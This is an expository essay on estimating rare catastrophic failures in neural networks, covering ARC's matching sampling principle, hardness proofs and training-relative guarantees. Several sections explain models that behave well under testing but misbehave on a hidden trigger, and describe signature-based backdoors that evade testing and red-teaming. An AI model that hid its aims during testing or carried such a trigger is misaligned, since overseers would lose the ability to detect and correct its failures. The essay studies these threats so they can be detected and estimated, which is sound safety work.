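# Tail-risk guarantees for networks from a known training process

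## Rare failures, training runs and what a guarantee promises

Tail-risk estimation means estimating how often a neural network will fail badly when such failures are so rare that ordinary testing will probably miss them. An estimator is an algorithm that takes in a network and returns a probability of failure. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient estimator is accurate for every possible network, so some researchers instead look for one that is accurate for networks from a known training process, or one that is given more information than the finished network.

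A neural network computes a function determined by its architecture and its weights. The architecture, which the designers fix in advance, specifies which arithmetic operations happen in which order. The weights θ are a long list of numbers used in those operations. Two networks with the same architecture but different weights may behave completely differently. We write M_θ for the network with weights θ, or M when the weights don't need to be specified.

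A training algorithm T starts from random weights and adjusts them a little at each step so that the network does better on the examples it has just seen. The choice and order of the examples are also random. All the random bits used in a run make up its seed, s. Once the data are fixed, the seed in principle determines the final weights, θ = T(s). The training record consists of the algorithm, the data, the seed and every intermediate state of the weights. Someone who downloads a finished model usually gets only θ.

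### Tail risk, and why testing misses it

The formal problem comes from the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, published in 2024. The center, ARC for short, works on the theory of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend. Its running example is an AI engineering assistant M that reads a project description x and suggests an action M(x). A catastrophe detector C is a program that reads the action and outputs 1 if it would cause large-scale harm and 0 if not. Given a distribution D over project descriptions, the tail risk of M is

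P(C(M(x)) = 1), with x drawn at random from D.

Many language models also pick their words partly at random. That changes little, because one can count the random bits as part of x.

The tail risk is a definite number once C and D are given, but it depends heavily on both. ARC does not know how to build a good C. Its default idea is a weaker, trusted AI system that has extra time and can question M about its plan, but ARC concedes that a much more capable M might find harmful actions that the weaker system has no chance of recognising. The choice of D matters because a network can be safe on one distribution and dangerous on another. Hilton (2025), in the talk *Low probability estimation*, imagines a model that checks every document for signs that the year is 2032, behaves well as long as it finds none, and does something else entirely once it does. Its tail risk is tiny on today's documents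 but close to one in 2032. Hilton cares about such small probabilities mainly because a change in the inputs can make them large.

The obvious way to estimate the risk is to draw N inputs from D, run the network on each and report the fraction that fail. *Low Probability Estimation*, an essay by a former ARC researcher, supposes that there is enough computing power for 10,000 runs. If a network's true risk is 1 in 100,000, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 90 percent. If the true risk is 1 in a trillion, the chance is 99.999999 percent. So about nine times out of ten, tests of two such networks both produce 10,000 harmless outputs and an estimated risk of zero. A test with no failures does support an upper bound on the risk of about 3/N at 95 percent confidence, or 3 in 10,000 here. Both networks' true risks are far below that bound, though they differ by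 a factor of ten million.

The difference matters because people now use these systems so heavily. ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, a figure cited in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026). At that volume, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean 25,000 failures a day, and a rate of 1 in a trillion would mean about one every 400 days. Larger tests help only up to a point, because rarer failures take more samples to measure. Liu and colleagues say that reliably estimating a probability of 1 in 100,000 takes around a million samples. At the same ratio, 1 in a trillion would take ten trillion.

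### Estimating a risk without a failing input

In 2024, ARC proposed estimating the risk from the network's internals, without finding an input on which it fails. Suppose that C flags an action only when 20 quantities are all too large, and that we can identify the features inside M that drive each quantity. If each feature is active on 1 input in 100, independently of the others, the estimated risk is (1/100)^20, or 10^−40, which is far too small to measure by testing.

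One way to do this is to follow a probability distribution through the network layer by layer. The estimator describes the inputs by a Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions, given by a mean and a table of covariances), finds the Gaussian that best fits the values after the first layer, and repeats this for each later layer up to C's output. ARC considers this method fundamentally flawed and gives a counterexample. Let h be a complicated function that outputs 1 on half of all inputs. The first layer outputs x and h(x), and the second layer computes h(x) again and checks that the two values agree. They always do, so the network always outputs 1. An estimator that cannot work out how h depends on x treats the two values as independent coin flips and estimates 0.5.

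The essay by the former ARC researcher raises a related worry about the inputs. Suppose a model misbehaves on prompts that are extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property occurs in 2 of every 10,000 prompts. Multiplying the three rates gives a probability of 8 in a trillion, but only if the properties are independent. Whether untrue prompts also tend to be unkind depends on the people who write them, and studying the weights may not reveal it. ARC replies that the estimator needs only as much information about such correlations as the model itself has. The researcher calls this position reasonable but, after a year at ARC, could not explain what one common version of it means.

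ARC argues that a rough estimate would be enough for its main purpose. A system that hides harmful aims during testing will occasionally misjudge whether it is being tested, so it will have a far higher rate of catastrophe than a benign system, even if both rates are tiny. This argument requires D to contain inputs that could fool the system. That requirement can fail, as in an old example from ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, where an AI behaves well until it sees the prime factors of a particular 2,048-bit number that nobody has yet factored. Any D that people can write down in advance gives those factors almost no probability, so even a perfectly accurate estimate would be practically zero.

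For several years the best results came from importance sampling, a standard statistical technique. It draws inputs from a distribution Q under which failures are common, rather than from D, and weights each failure by D(x)/Q(x) to correct the bias. The estimate is correct on average for any Q that can produce every failure D can. But Q must be chosen carefully, because if it concentrates on a small subset of the failures, a few samples with enormous weights can dominate the estimate.

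Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared the two approaches on small transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, with one, two and four layers. As a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe, they used the event that the network ranks one particular, randomly chosen token (a word or piece of a word) above all others. They measured the true probabilities, which lay between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, with about four billion runs, while each estimator could use only roughly 65,000. Importance sampling did best, followed by the best method based on internals, and both did better than plain sampling. The internals method splits the final hidden state of each of n runs into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. This gives n² artificial states to check, on the assumption that the parts are independent.

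That ranking has not held up in every respect. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) objected to one step in the benchmark's scoring. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's outputs using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Without the adjustment, importance sampling over inputs often finds no triggering input for the rarest tokens and estimates their probability as zero. Parulekar and Liu's own method moves in stages through the space of final-layer activations towards the region where the model outputs the target token. With overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it beat all the earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer networks and tied with the recombination method on the two-layer one. It still draws samples, though from a fitted model of the activations, so it is some way from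 the method ARC has in mind, which would work from the weights alone.

Newer methods can estimate rare failures in larger models with far fewer samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, fix a single query and estimate how often the model's randomly sampled answers to it are harmful. They make an unsafe copy of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations, sample from the copy, and reweight the results. Their estimates match brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. When Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, answered 313 harmful requests once each with its most likely words, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of them. In 10,000 random tries per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them. The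 choice of D matters here too, since innocent rewordings of a request changed the estimated probability by several orders of magnitude. Liu and colleagues need no unsafe copy. They use a technique from physics simulation to shift sampling, midway through generation, towards partial answers that seem likely to become harmful.

All these sampling methods depend on reaching failures, or at least getting close enough to be guided towards them. Hilton describes a model that fails only on inputs that hash to a long string of zeros. Hash functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, so no search is likely to find such an input. However, the weights still contain the branch that checks the hash, and an estimator that reads weights might find it.

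The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) best evidence that reading weights can beat sampling is its 2026 paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, which studies a much simpler case, multilayer perceptrons (the plainest kind of neural network) with random, untrained weights. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, ARC's algorithm in some cases matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, without running the network. Using about as much computation as N samples, it sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N to within 30 percent. The method relies on the weights being random. For trained networks, ARC expects the estimator to need advice, written π, a string that identifies the structure training has put into the weights.

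### What can vary in a guarantee

ARC measured its estimator's accuracy on average over random weights, which is a much weaker guarantee than accuracy for every network. A guarantee for an estimator has several parts, and each can change independently.

One difference between guarantees is which networks they cover. An arbitrary-weights guarantee covers every θ, including weights that an adversary has chosen with the estimator in mind. A training-relative guarantee covers only θ = T(s), and the estimate need only be accurate on average over the seed s or with high probability. ARC's random networks are the limiting case, in which T draws the weights at random and does not train them.

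The estimator's input can also vary. It may receive θ alone, θ with advice, the whole training record, or θ with a clean reference model, a second network that people trust not to have the failure in question. Extra information cannot make the task harder, but whoever supplies it may be mistaken or dishonest.

The estimator's running time also needs a limit, because with unlimited time it could run the network on every input, which would take about 10^30 runs for 100-bit inputs. In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center conjectures that reading structure can always do at least as well as sampling, which it calls the matching sampling principle. The paper lets the estimator run for about as long as N runs of the network.

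A guarantee can be uninformative because of how it measures error. The same conjecture requires a squared error of at most 1/N times the variance of the network's output. If the output is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, and the tail risk is p, that variance is p(1 − p). An estimator that always outputs 0 has a squared error of p², which meets the bound whenever p is below roughly 1/N. With N = 10,000, it meets the bound whether the risk is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a trillion. So when the risk is too small for sampling to measure reliably, an estimator can meet the bound without examining the network at all. ARC says it aims only to match sampling in the worst case, and it expects its estimators to do far better than the bound on networks with a lot of structure, including trained ones.

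Wu and Hilton used a stricter measure, the Itakura–Saito loss, which equals p/q − ln(p/q) − 1 for a true risk p and an estimate q. The loss is 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high, 6.7 for one ten times too low, and infinite for an estimate of zero. The choice among strict measures also affects which method looks best. When Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates heavily, the recombination method scored better than theirs because it tends to overestimate.

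### Some terms from cryptography

An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of its input size n, such as n² or n³. Trying all 2^n strings of n bits is not efficient. A quantity is negligible if, as n grows, it shrinks faster than one divided by every fixed power of n.

Two distributions are computationally indistinguishable if no efficient algorithm, given a sample from one of them, can tell which it came from with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. Statistical closeness is a stronger property, which requires the two distributions to give nearly the same probability to every event, so that even unlimited computing power barely helps to tell them apart. An efficient estimator must give much the same answers on two computationally indistinguishable families of networks, even if one family is safe and the other is not.

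A pseudorandom generator shows how much the two notions can differ. It is an efficient procedure G that stretches a short random string into a longer one that looks random. Suppose G turns 128 random bits into 256. It can produce at most 2^128 of the 2^256 possible strings, a tiny fraction, so its output is statistically far from 256 coin flips. Anyone with time to run G on all 2^128 short strings could tell the two apart almost without error, but if G is a good generator, no efficient algorithm can distinguish them. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, but cryptographers assume they do because certain problems appear to be hard.

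A digital signature scheme uses a pair of keys. The owner of the secret key can sign any message, and everyone else can check the signature with the public key. The scheme is secure if no efficient forger, even after seeing many valid signatures, can produce one for a new message. Because signatures are easy to check but infeasible to forge, they are suitable for building a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a network and activates with a special input, called the trigger. The attacker puts the checking procedure and the public key into the weights, so that the network misbehaves only when its input carries a valid signature. Someone who reads those weights may well find the check and still be unable to write an input that passes it.

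## Why no efficient estimator can be right about every network

Complexity theory and cryptography each give a reason to think that no efficient estimator can have an arbitrary-weights guarantee. The argument from complexity theory assumes only that P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved, and it leaves open whether the hard networks occur in practice. The argument from cryptography needs stronger assumptions, but it shows how to construct networks on which every efficient estimator fails.

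### A network that contains a 3-SAT formula

A 3-CNF formula is a list of clauses about variables that are either true or false. Each clause lists up to three variables, some with a "not" in front, and at least one item on the list must hold. The Alignment Research Center gives an example with three clauses and five variables:

(x1 or not x3 or x4) and (not x2 or x3 or not x5) and (x2 or not x4 or x5)

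Each clause rules out 4 of the 32 possible settings of the variables, and no setting breaks two clauses at once, so 20 settings satisfy the formula. A random setting therefore satisfies it with probability 5/8. Counting this way becomes infeasible for large formulas. Even deciding whether a formula has any satisfying setting, a problem called 3-SAT, is NP-complete. An efficient algorithm for 3-SAT would give an efficient algorithm for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, so if P ≠ NP, 3-SAT has no efficient algorithm.

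A small neural network can evaluate the formula. It represents true as 1 and false as 0, and it uses ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The unit ReLU(x3 − x1 − x4) outputs 1 if x3 is true and x1 and x4 are false, which is the only way to break the first clause, and 0 for every other setting. With one such unit per clause, the sum of their outputs is the number v of broken clauses. A last unit computes ReLU(1 − v), which is 1 if the setting satisfies the whole formula and 0 if not. Only the weights encode the formula, so the same architecture with different weights can evaluate a different formula.

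If an output of 1 counts as a catastrophe and D is the uniform distribution over settings of n variables, the tail risk is the fraction of settings that satisfy the formula. This fraction is 0 if the formula is unsatisfiable and at least 2^−n otherwise. An estimator that is right to within some fixed factor, even a factor of a million, must return 0 for every unsatisfiable formula and a positive number for every satisfiable one, so its output would decide 3-SAT. So if P ≠ NP, no efficient estimator is this accurate for all weights. The argument depends on measuring error as a ratio. About ten thousand random settings are enough to estimate the tail risk to within an absolute error of 0.01, whatever the formula.

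Computing the risk exactly appears to be harder still. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) studies counting the inputs on which a network violates a safety property. In its reduction, each satisfying setting of a formula corresponds to exactly one violating input. Counting violations is therefore #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. The paper also presents an exact counter, which uses a verification tool to check whether a region of inputs contains both violations and safe inputs. If it does, the counter cuts the region in half and checks each half. The counter found 8,951 violations on a toy network with 10,201 possible inputs, but it cannot handle even moderately large networks.

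Restricting the architecture to narrow networks does not make the problem much easier. The usual reductions from 3-SAT use at least one unit per variable, so the networks get wider as the formulas grow, which leaves the difficulty of narrow networks open. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that for ReLU networks only four units wide, but as deep as necessary, it is NP-complete to decide whether any input between 0 and 1 produces a given output. The construction packs all n variables into one number, written in base 4 with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false, and the layers of the network read off the digits in turn. If the inputs must be valid encodings of this kind, a width of three is enough for NP-completeness, and counting the encodings on which the network outputs zero is #P-complete. The paper gives an efficient algorithm only for width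 one.

NP-hardness is about the worst case. Every efficient estimator must fail on some formulas, but those formulas may never come up in practice. For formulas with random clauses, a crude method does fairly well. A clause with three different variables holds with probability 7/8, so an estimator that treats m such clauses as independent returns (7/8)^m. For the example above that gives 0.67, against a true value of 0.625. ARC also describes a refinement for formulas in which most variables appear without a "not". In such formulas, the clauses tend to hold together when many variables are true, so the estimator computes a separate product for each possible number of true variables and then averages. For random clauses, even the crude estimate is exactly right on average over formulas, but it can be very wrong for a formula selected because it is unusually easy to satisfy.

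So P ≠ NP alone does not rule out an estimator that is right about nearly all the networks anyone is likely to produce. Ruling that out requires a way to generate networks that are typically hard to estimate.

### Two families that look the same

Let P0 and P1 be two probability distributions over weights. Suppose that every network from P0 has a tail risk of at most a, and every network from P1 has a tail risk of at least b, where b is larger than a. Suppose also that P0 and P1 are computationally indistinguishable, so an efficient test can tell them apart with at most a negligible advantage ε.

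Given a threshold t between a and b, we call an estimate correct if it is below t for a network from P0, or at or above t for a network from P1. This standard is lenient. An estimator meets it with t at the midpoint if its error is always less than half the gap between a and b. If a is positive, an estimator that is always within a factor smaller than √(b/a) of the true value also meets it, with t = √(ab).

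Any efficient estimator can now serve as a test for telling P0 from P1. Run it on θ, and guess P1 if the estimate is at least t and P0 otherwise. Let δ be the probability that the estimator is wrong on a network from P0, which is also the probability that the test guesses P1 for such a network. Since the test is efficient, it must guess P1 about equally often on both distributions. For a network from P1, then, it guesses P1 with probability at most δ + ε. But on those networks a guess of P1 means that the estimate was correct. So

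P(estimator is wrong on a network from P1) ≥ 1 − δ − ε.

An estimator that is right on 99 percent of the networks from P0 is wrong on nearly 99 percent of those from P1. On an even mixture of the two, it is right at most (1 + ε)/2 of the time, hardly better than a coin flip.

The proof applies to any efficient estimator that is given only θ. The estimator may run the network on samples, trace distributions through the layers, use random numbers, or be another neural network trained for the task. The proof does not cover an estimator that also receives the secret used to build the network.

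### The generator example

We still need to find P0 and P1. Let G be a pseudorandom generator that turns n random bits into 2n bits. Cryptographers often use such length-doubling generators, and *PAC Learning to Sample* (2026) describes how to build pseudorandom functions from one. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) notes that cryptographic generators exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert on typical outputs.

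The network takes an n-bit input x, computes G(x), and fails if the result equals y, a fixed 2n-bit string that is part of the weights. A neural network can do this because a network of simple threshold units can compute any Boolean circuit without extra depth. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) includes a proof. Let D be the uniform distribution over n-bit inputs.

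In a network drawn from P0, y is chosen at random from all 2^(2n) strings. G can produce at most 2^n of them, so y is an output of G with probability at most 2^−n. Otherwise, no input makes the network fail, and its tail risk is exactly 0. In a network drawn from P1, y = G(k), where k is a secret n-bit string chosen at random. This network fails on x = k, so its tail risk is at least 2^−n.

The two kinds of network differ only in y, which is random in P0 and the output of G in P1. Anyone who could efficiently tell the networks apart could also tell the output of G from random bits, by putting a string into the network as y and running the test. That would contradict the assumption about G. So an efficient estimator that correctly reports zero for nearly all the harmless networks also reports zero, or something too close to it, for nearly all the networks with a secret failing input. A few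 networks from P0 do have a positive risk, but this adds only 2^−n to the error terms in the proof.

With n = 40, the risk of a network from P1 is at least 2^−40, or about 9 × 10^−13. But a 40-bit secret is short enough to find by brute force, since a computer that evaluates G ten million times a second could try all 1.1 trillion or so possible inputs in about 30 hours. Cryptographers use secrets that are too long for this, such as 128 bits. The guaranteed minimum risk is then only about 3 × 10^−39, so random inputs would in practice never trigger the failure, although anyone who knew k could trigger it at will.

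The argument applies to estimates for individual networks. It does not prevent an estimator from being right on average over both families. ARC discusses a similar collection, in which half the functions are 0 everywhere, the other half equal 1 on a single input out of N, and no one can easily tell which are which. It considers 1/(2N) a reasonable estimate for any function in the collection. For an even mixture of P0 and P1 with n = 40, the corresponding estimate is 2^−41. That is about right as an average, but it is half the true risk for a network with a single failing input, and it is wrong by an infinite factor for a harmless network, whose true risk is zero.

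### A backdoor that testers cannot set off

In the generator example, a person who reads the weights can see both G and y and still not know whether the network ever fails. The best-known theorem about hidden failures in neural networks covers a different case, where failing inputs certainly exist but nobody without a key can find one.

Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that hires an outside firm to train a model for deciding loan applications. The firm wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few insignificant bits of it. In their warm-up construction, which uses a checksum, the firm divides the input's coordinates into n groups and picks n random bits. Whenever the parities of the groups match those bits, the model gives whatever answer the input specifies. A given input matches by accident with probability 2^−n, and changing at most n coordinates makes any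 input match. However, the n bits are in the weights, so anyone who reads the weights can use the backdoor too.

A digital signature removes that weakness. The firm divides each input into three parts: ordinary content w, one bit y that encodes the answer it wants, and a block σ long enough for a signature. The altered model checks whether σ is a valid signature on w and y under a public key in its weights. If so, it gives the answer that y specifies, and otherwise it gives the original model's answer. To activate the backdoor, the firm sets y and uses its secret key to write a valid signature into σ, which changes at most n + 1 bits of the application if signatures are n bits long.

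The theorem holds for every training procedure, assuming that strongly unforgeable signature schemes exist, which follows from the existence of one-way functions. Any efficient detector that can query the model on inputs of its choice, but cannot see the weights, has at most a negligible advantage in telling the altered model from the original. The two models differ only on inputs with a valid signature, so a detector that found a difference would have forged one. For the same reason, even someone who has all the weights of the altered model cannot efficiently find an input on which the two differ. Collecting applications that the firm has already doctored does not help them find new ones.

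Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu (2026) point out in *Backdoors in ML Models*, lecture notes from an MIT course, that someone who reads the weights can still find the signature check. One version of the construction puts the signature at the end of the input, and for this version they suggest the simple defence of overwriting those coordinates with random bits before running the model.

The signature backdoor and the generator example defeat different methods. The signature backdoor defeats any method that needs to find a failing input, including ordinary testing, red-teaming and adversarial training, but not necessarily an estimator that reads weights. An estimator that identifies the signature check can conclude that failing inputs exist, because every message has a valid signature, and may be able to work out roughly how rare they are. In the generator example, identifying the mechanism is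 not enough, because whether the network can fail at all depends on whether y is an output of G.

Goldwasser and colleagues also planted backdoors that stay hidden even from someone who can read the weights, but only in networks with one hidden layer of random features. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) have since extended results of this kind to deeper networks.

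### Why the hardness is confined to the tail

These constructions can hide only failures that are too rare for ordinary testing to measure. The variance of an output of 0 or 1 is at most 1/4, so a moderate multiple of 1/(b − a)² random runs is enough to separate networks with risk at most a from networks with risk at least b. When a is 0, far fewer runs are needed, since about 3/b runs without a failure rule out a risk of b at 95 percent confidence. If drawing inputs and checking outputs takes little computation, sampling can therefore distinguish P0 from P1 efficiently whenever 1/(b − a) grows no faster than a fixed power of n. So if P0 and P1 are indistinguishable, the difference between their risks must be negligible, even though the ratio of those risks may be infinite. The difficulty of any particular case is also limited. A few trillion runs can always distinguish a risk of 1 in a trillion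 from zero, so cryptography can rule out only methods that need much less computation than that.

### The guarantee has to cover both families

ARC accepts that no efficient estimator can handle the worst case. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an essay by one of its researchers, concedes that the usual ways of analysing a model's weights would be hopeless in the worst case if an adversary could obfuscate them. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that efficient analysis reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. A related paper, *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), finds that efficient defence against backdoors is impossible for classes of functions rich enough to support obfuscation. ARC therefore studies a different problem, in which the analysis follows the network through its training instead of starting from finished weights of unknown origin.

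Changing the problem in this way can help because the two-distribution argument refutes a guarantee only if the guarantee covers both P0 and P1. An arbitrary-weights guarantee always covers both, but a training-relative guarantee covers only the networks that T produces. Suppose that T draws 2n random bits and installs them as y. All its networks then come from P0, and an estimator that returns 0 is right with probability at least 1 − 2^−n over the seed. The same estimator is wrong about every network from P1, but the guarantee does not cover those networks. The restriction to T weakens the 3-SAT argument in a similar way, since a formula that defeats the estimator matters only if T has a real chance of producing it. One version of the conjecture in the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* has this form. It fixes the training algorithm and requires accuracy on average over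 the seed.

Under the same assumption about G, no efficient test on the weights θ can tell whether a network came from P0 or P1, so nobody can efficiently check from θ whether the guarantee applies. Anyone who relies on the estimate must know from some other source that the network came from T, with a seed that nobody chose for a purpose.

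## Guarantees that average over the training seed

A guarantee restricted to one training algorithm can still promise different things, depending on what the estimator gets to see. From the strongest to the weakest, the possible promises are:

1. The estimator receives θ and is accurate for every θ.
2. The estimator receives θ = T(s) and is accurate on average over a random seed s.
3. The estimator receives θ = T(s) with its seed and the rest of the training record, and is accurate on average over s.
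4. The estimator receives all of that and a clean reference model, and is accurate on average over s.

An estimator that satisfies one of these guarantees also satisfies all the later ones, since it need not use any extra information. The two-distribution argument against estimators assumes that the guarantee covers both the harmless family P0 and the dangerous family P1, and that all the information available to the estimator looks the same for both. A weaker guarantee might remove these assumptions, but a guarantee for every θ leaves both in place.

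Restricting the guarantee to T removes the premise about coverage only if T does not itself produce both families. Suppose the seed starts with a coin flip. On heads, T draws y at random, and on tails, it draws a secret k and sets y = G(k). This T is efficient, and half its networks come from each family, so an estimator that sees only θ can again barely do better than guessing which family the network came from.

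If the estimator also sees the training record, the two families no longer look alike. In this example the record contains the coin flip and, after tails, the secret k, so the estimator can read off the answer. A record may not always help this much, because a training run might arrive at a dangerous y without computing k.

A clean reference model can also help distinguish an output of G from a random string if it is an earlier copy of the same network. If its y differs from the one in θ, something has changed y since the copy was made. A separately trained reference with its own random y does not help, because an output of G and a random string still look alike when compared with a second random string.

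### Matching sampling, with advice

In the matching sampling principle, the central conjecture of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an estimator is given advice π about the network's structure. ARC splits the network's input into a context c and a remainder x, both random. The estimator is told c and has to estimate the average output over x. Without the split, the conjecture would be that every network has some short π with which an estimator does as well as sampling. ARC points out that this doesn't quite make sense, because π could just contain the answer. With the split, a short π cannot list all the answers, because π cannot depend on c and a context of 100 bits has 2^100 possible values.

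Let M_θ now include the catastrophe detector, so that its output is a number, and write Est for the estimator. The principle says that every architecture M has an estimator Est, and every θ has advice π of length at most O(|θ|), such that for every tolerance ε > 0:

- Est(θ, π, c, ε) runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²);
- 𝔼_c[(Est(θ, π, c, ε) − 𝔼_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · 𝔼_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))];
- Est is mechanistic.

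Here 𝔼 is an average, Var is a variance, and O(·) allows a constant factor. The time limit is the time needed to run the network on N = 1/ε² random inputs, and the error limit is the average squared error of that method. ARC asks for accuracy only on average over c because M might run c as a program on x. Accuracy for every c would then require predicting the behaviour of every program, using advice written before the program was known.

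It is not much use to know that good advice exists if nobody can find it. ARC's "train and explain" version of the principle addresses this. For every training algorithm T, which maps a seed s to weights, it asks for an explaining algorithm E, which maps the same seed to advice and runs in time O(Time(T)). The error is now an average over seeds as well as contexts:

𝔼_{c,s}[(Est(T(s), E(s), c, ε) − 𝔼_x[M_{T(s)}(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · 𝔼_{c,s}[Var_x(M_{T(s)}(c, x))].

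ARC imagines that E processes the training run as it happens, adding to its explanation as T builds structure in the weights. The estimator receives only the advice that E produces from the record of the run, not the record itself. The conjecture says that for each T there is some E, so E can depend on T. If E takes as long as T, producing the advice doubles the compute used for training, which ARC considers a small increase.

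The original version is the special case in which T and E have unlimited computing power. Such a T can search through all possible weights and return the ones on which the estimator does worst, whatever the seed. Averaging over seeds then offers no protection, so the guarantee has to hold for every θ. An unlimited E can search for the most helpful π. Limiting T makes the practical version easier to satisfy, because the guarantee need not cover weights that take too long to find, but limiting E makes it harder, because E must be able to find good advice in about the time that training takes.

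### The undefined word

The principle would be trivial if the estimator did not have to be "mechanistic", because ordinary sampling meets the limits on time and error. Most of the conjecture's content therefore depends on the meaning of "mechanistic", which ARC has not formally defined.

Informally, a mechanistic estimator deduces its answer from the structure of the network. Suppose a rough argument gives an initial estimate of 0 for the average output, and the estimator then runs the network on 100 of its 2^n possible inputs and gets an output of 1 each time. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator should return 100/2^n, because the runs establish the output on only 100 inputs and there is no reason yet to expect the same output on the others. If the network always outputs 1, the advice has to include an explanation of why.

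The essay by one of ARC's researchers extends this rule to every part of a network. If two neurons are correlated on 100 samples, the estimator must not treat them as correlated in general. It can still use random numbers to choose which inputs to examine, as long as it doesn't treat those inputs as representative. The essay connects this to deception, since a model that hides its aims may behave well on every input that anyone tests.

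This is a bold conjecture. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that it would make it possible to estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play, by reasoning from the rules of chess and the strengths and weaknesses of the two strategies.

ARC spent about a person-year looking for a formal substitute for the word "mechanistic". The squared error of sampling falls as 1/N with N samples, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always beats sampling by a logarithmic factor, which would make its "cumulative squared error" finite. Researchers or AI systems could then have looked for mechanistic estimators by searching for any estimator that beats sampling by this much. In December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported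 a counterexample in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*. An internal OpenAI model had found it, and they verified it in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The counterexample disproves a version of the conjecture that counts queries instead of computing time, and it makes the main version very likely false. The matching sampling principle is unaffected because it only requires an estimator to do as well as sampling.

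Another weakness of the substitute was that quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which replace random inputs with evenly spread ones, often beat sampling by the required margin without being mechanistic. They still rely on the assumption that the inputs they have run are typical of the rest.

### From an average to one model

A guarantee about the average over seeds gives only limited information about the particular trained model someone has. If A is the average squared error over seeds, then by Markov's inequality at most 1 seed in k has a squared error above kA, since otherwise those seeds alone would push the average above A.

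Suppose that the estimator competes with N = 10,000 samples and that models from T have an average tail risk of 1 in a million. For an output of 0 or 1, the variance is at most about 10^−6, so the principle allows an average squared error of 10^−10. With k = 100, Markov's inequality says that the squared error is at most 10^−8 for at least 99 percent of seeds, which puts the estimate within 1 in 10,000 of the true risk. That margin is 100 times the average risk. Reducing it to a tenth of the average risk for 99 percent of seeds requires N to be 10 billion, by the same calculation.

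The guarantee is better for detecting large risks than for measuring small ones. Suppose nearly all models from T have a risk of 1 in a million, and the estimator is exactly right about them. On a few seeds, however, T produces a model that fails half the time, and the estimator returns zero. Each of those mistakes has a squared error of 1/4, so the allowance of 10^−10 permits them on only about 4 seeds in ten billion. If the ordinary models have a risk of 1 percent instead, the allowance rises to about 10^−6, which permits them on about 4 seeds in a million. In both cases, the bound limits how many bad seeds the estimator may miss, but it does not show whether a given model came from one of them.

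In the generator example, an estimator can satisfy a guarantee that averages over seeds without examining the network. Suppose T draws the 2n bits of y at random. Any given input x makes the network fail only if y equals G(x), which has probability 2^−2n. The expected risk over seeds is therefore 2^−2n, so an estimator that always returns this number is right on average, though it is wrong about every individual network. With n = 40, it returns 2^−80, or about 8 × 10^−25, while the true risk is either zero or at least 2^−40.

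This estimator even meets the principle's accuracy requirement. Assume for simplicity that G never produces the same output twice. Then a fraction 2^−n of the seeds give a network with risk 2^−n, and the rest give a risk of zero. The average squared error of the constant estimate is 2^−3n(1 − 2^−n), and the average variance of the output is 2^−2n(1 − 2^−n). Their ratio is 2^−n, so the constant estimate does as well as sampling for every N up to 2^n. For larger N, there is enough time to try every input. This argument uses neither the hardness of inverting G nor the particular y in the weights, which is why trivial estimators are a problem for guarantees of this kind.

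In its earlier *Research update*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) considered an accuracy property of this sort, which requires an estimator's errors to average zero over a distribution of problems, given the arguments it has received. ARC rejected the property after running into obstacles with two test problems, products of jointly normal variables and permanents of matrices, even when the set of arguments was small and simple.

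### Random half-spaces

Most guarantees obtained so far are for untrained objects. awestover's *Mechanistic Probability Estimation* divides ARC's programme into three settings: random problems, worst-case problems with optimised advice, and trained problems, where the advice must be learned during training on the same computing budget. In the random setting there is no structure to explain, so the advice can be empty and the estimator needs only θ.

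The earliest of these problems is geometric. Each of k random directions v_1, …, v_k in n-dimensional space defines a half-space, the set of points x for which v_i · x is at least 0. The task is to estimate the fraction of all directions x that lie in every half-space. This fraction is also the probability that a single layer of k ReLU units with weight vectors −v_1, …, −v_k outputs all zeros. Its average over draws of the v_i is 2^−k, or about 1 in a million for k = 20, so the estimator must capture how far a particular draw departs from that average.

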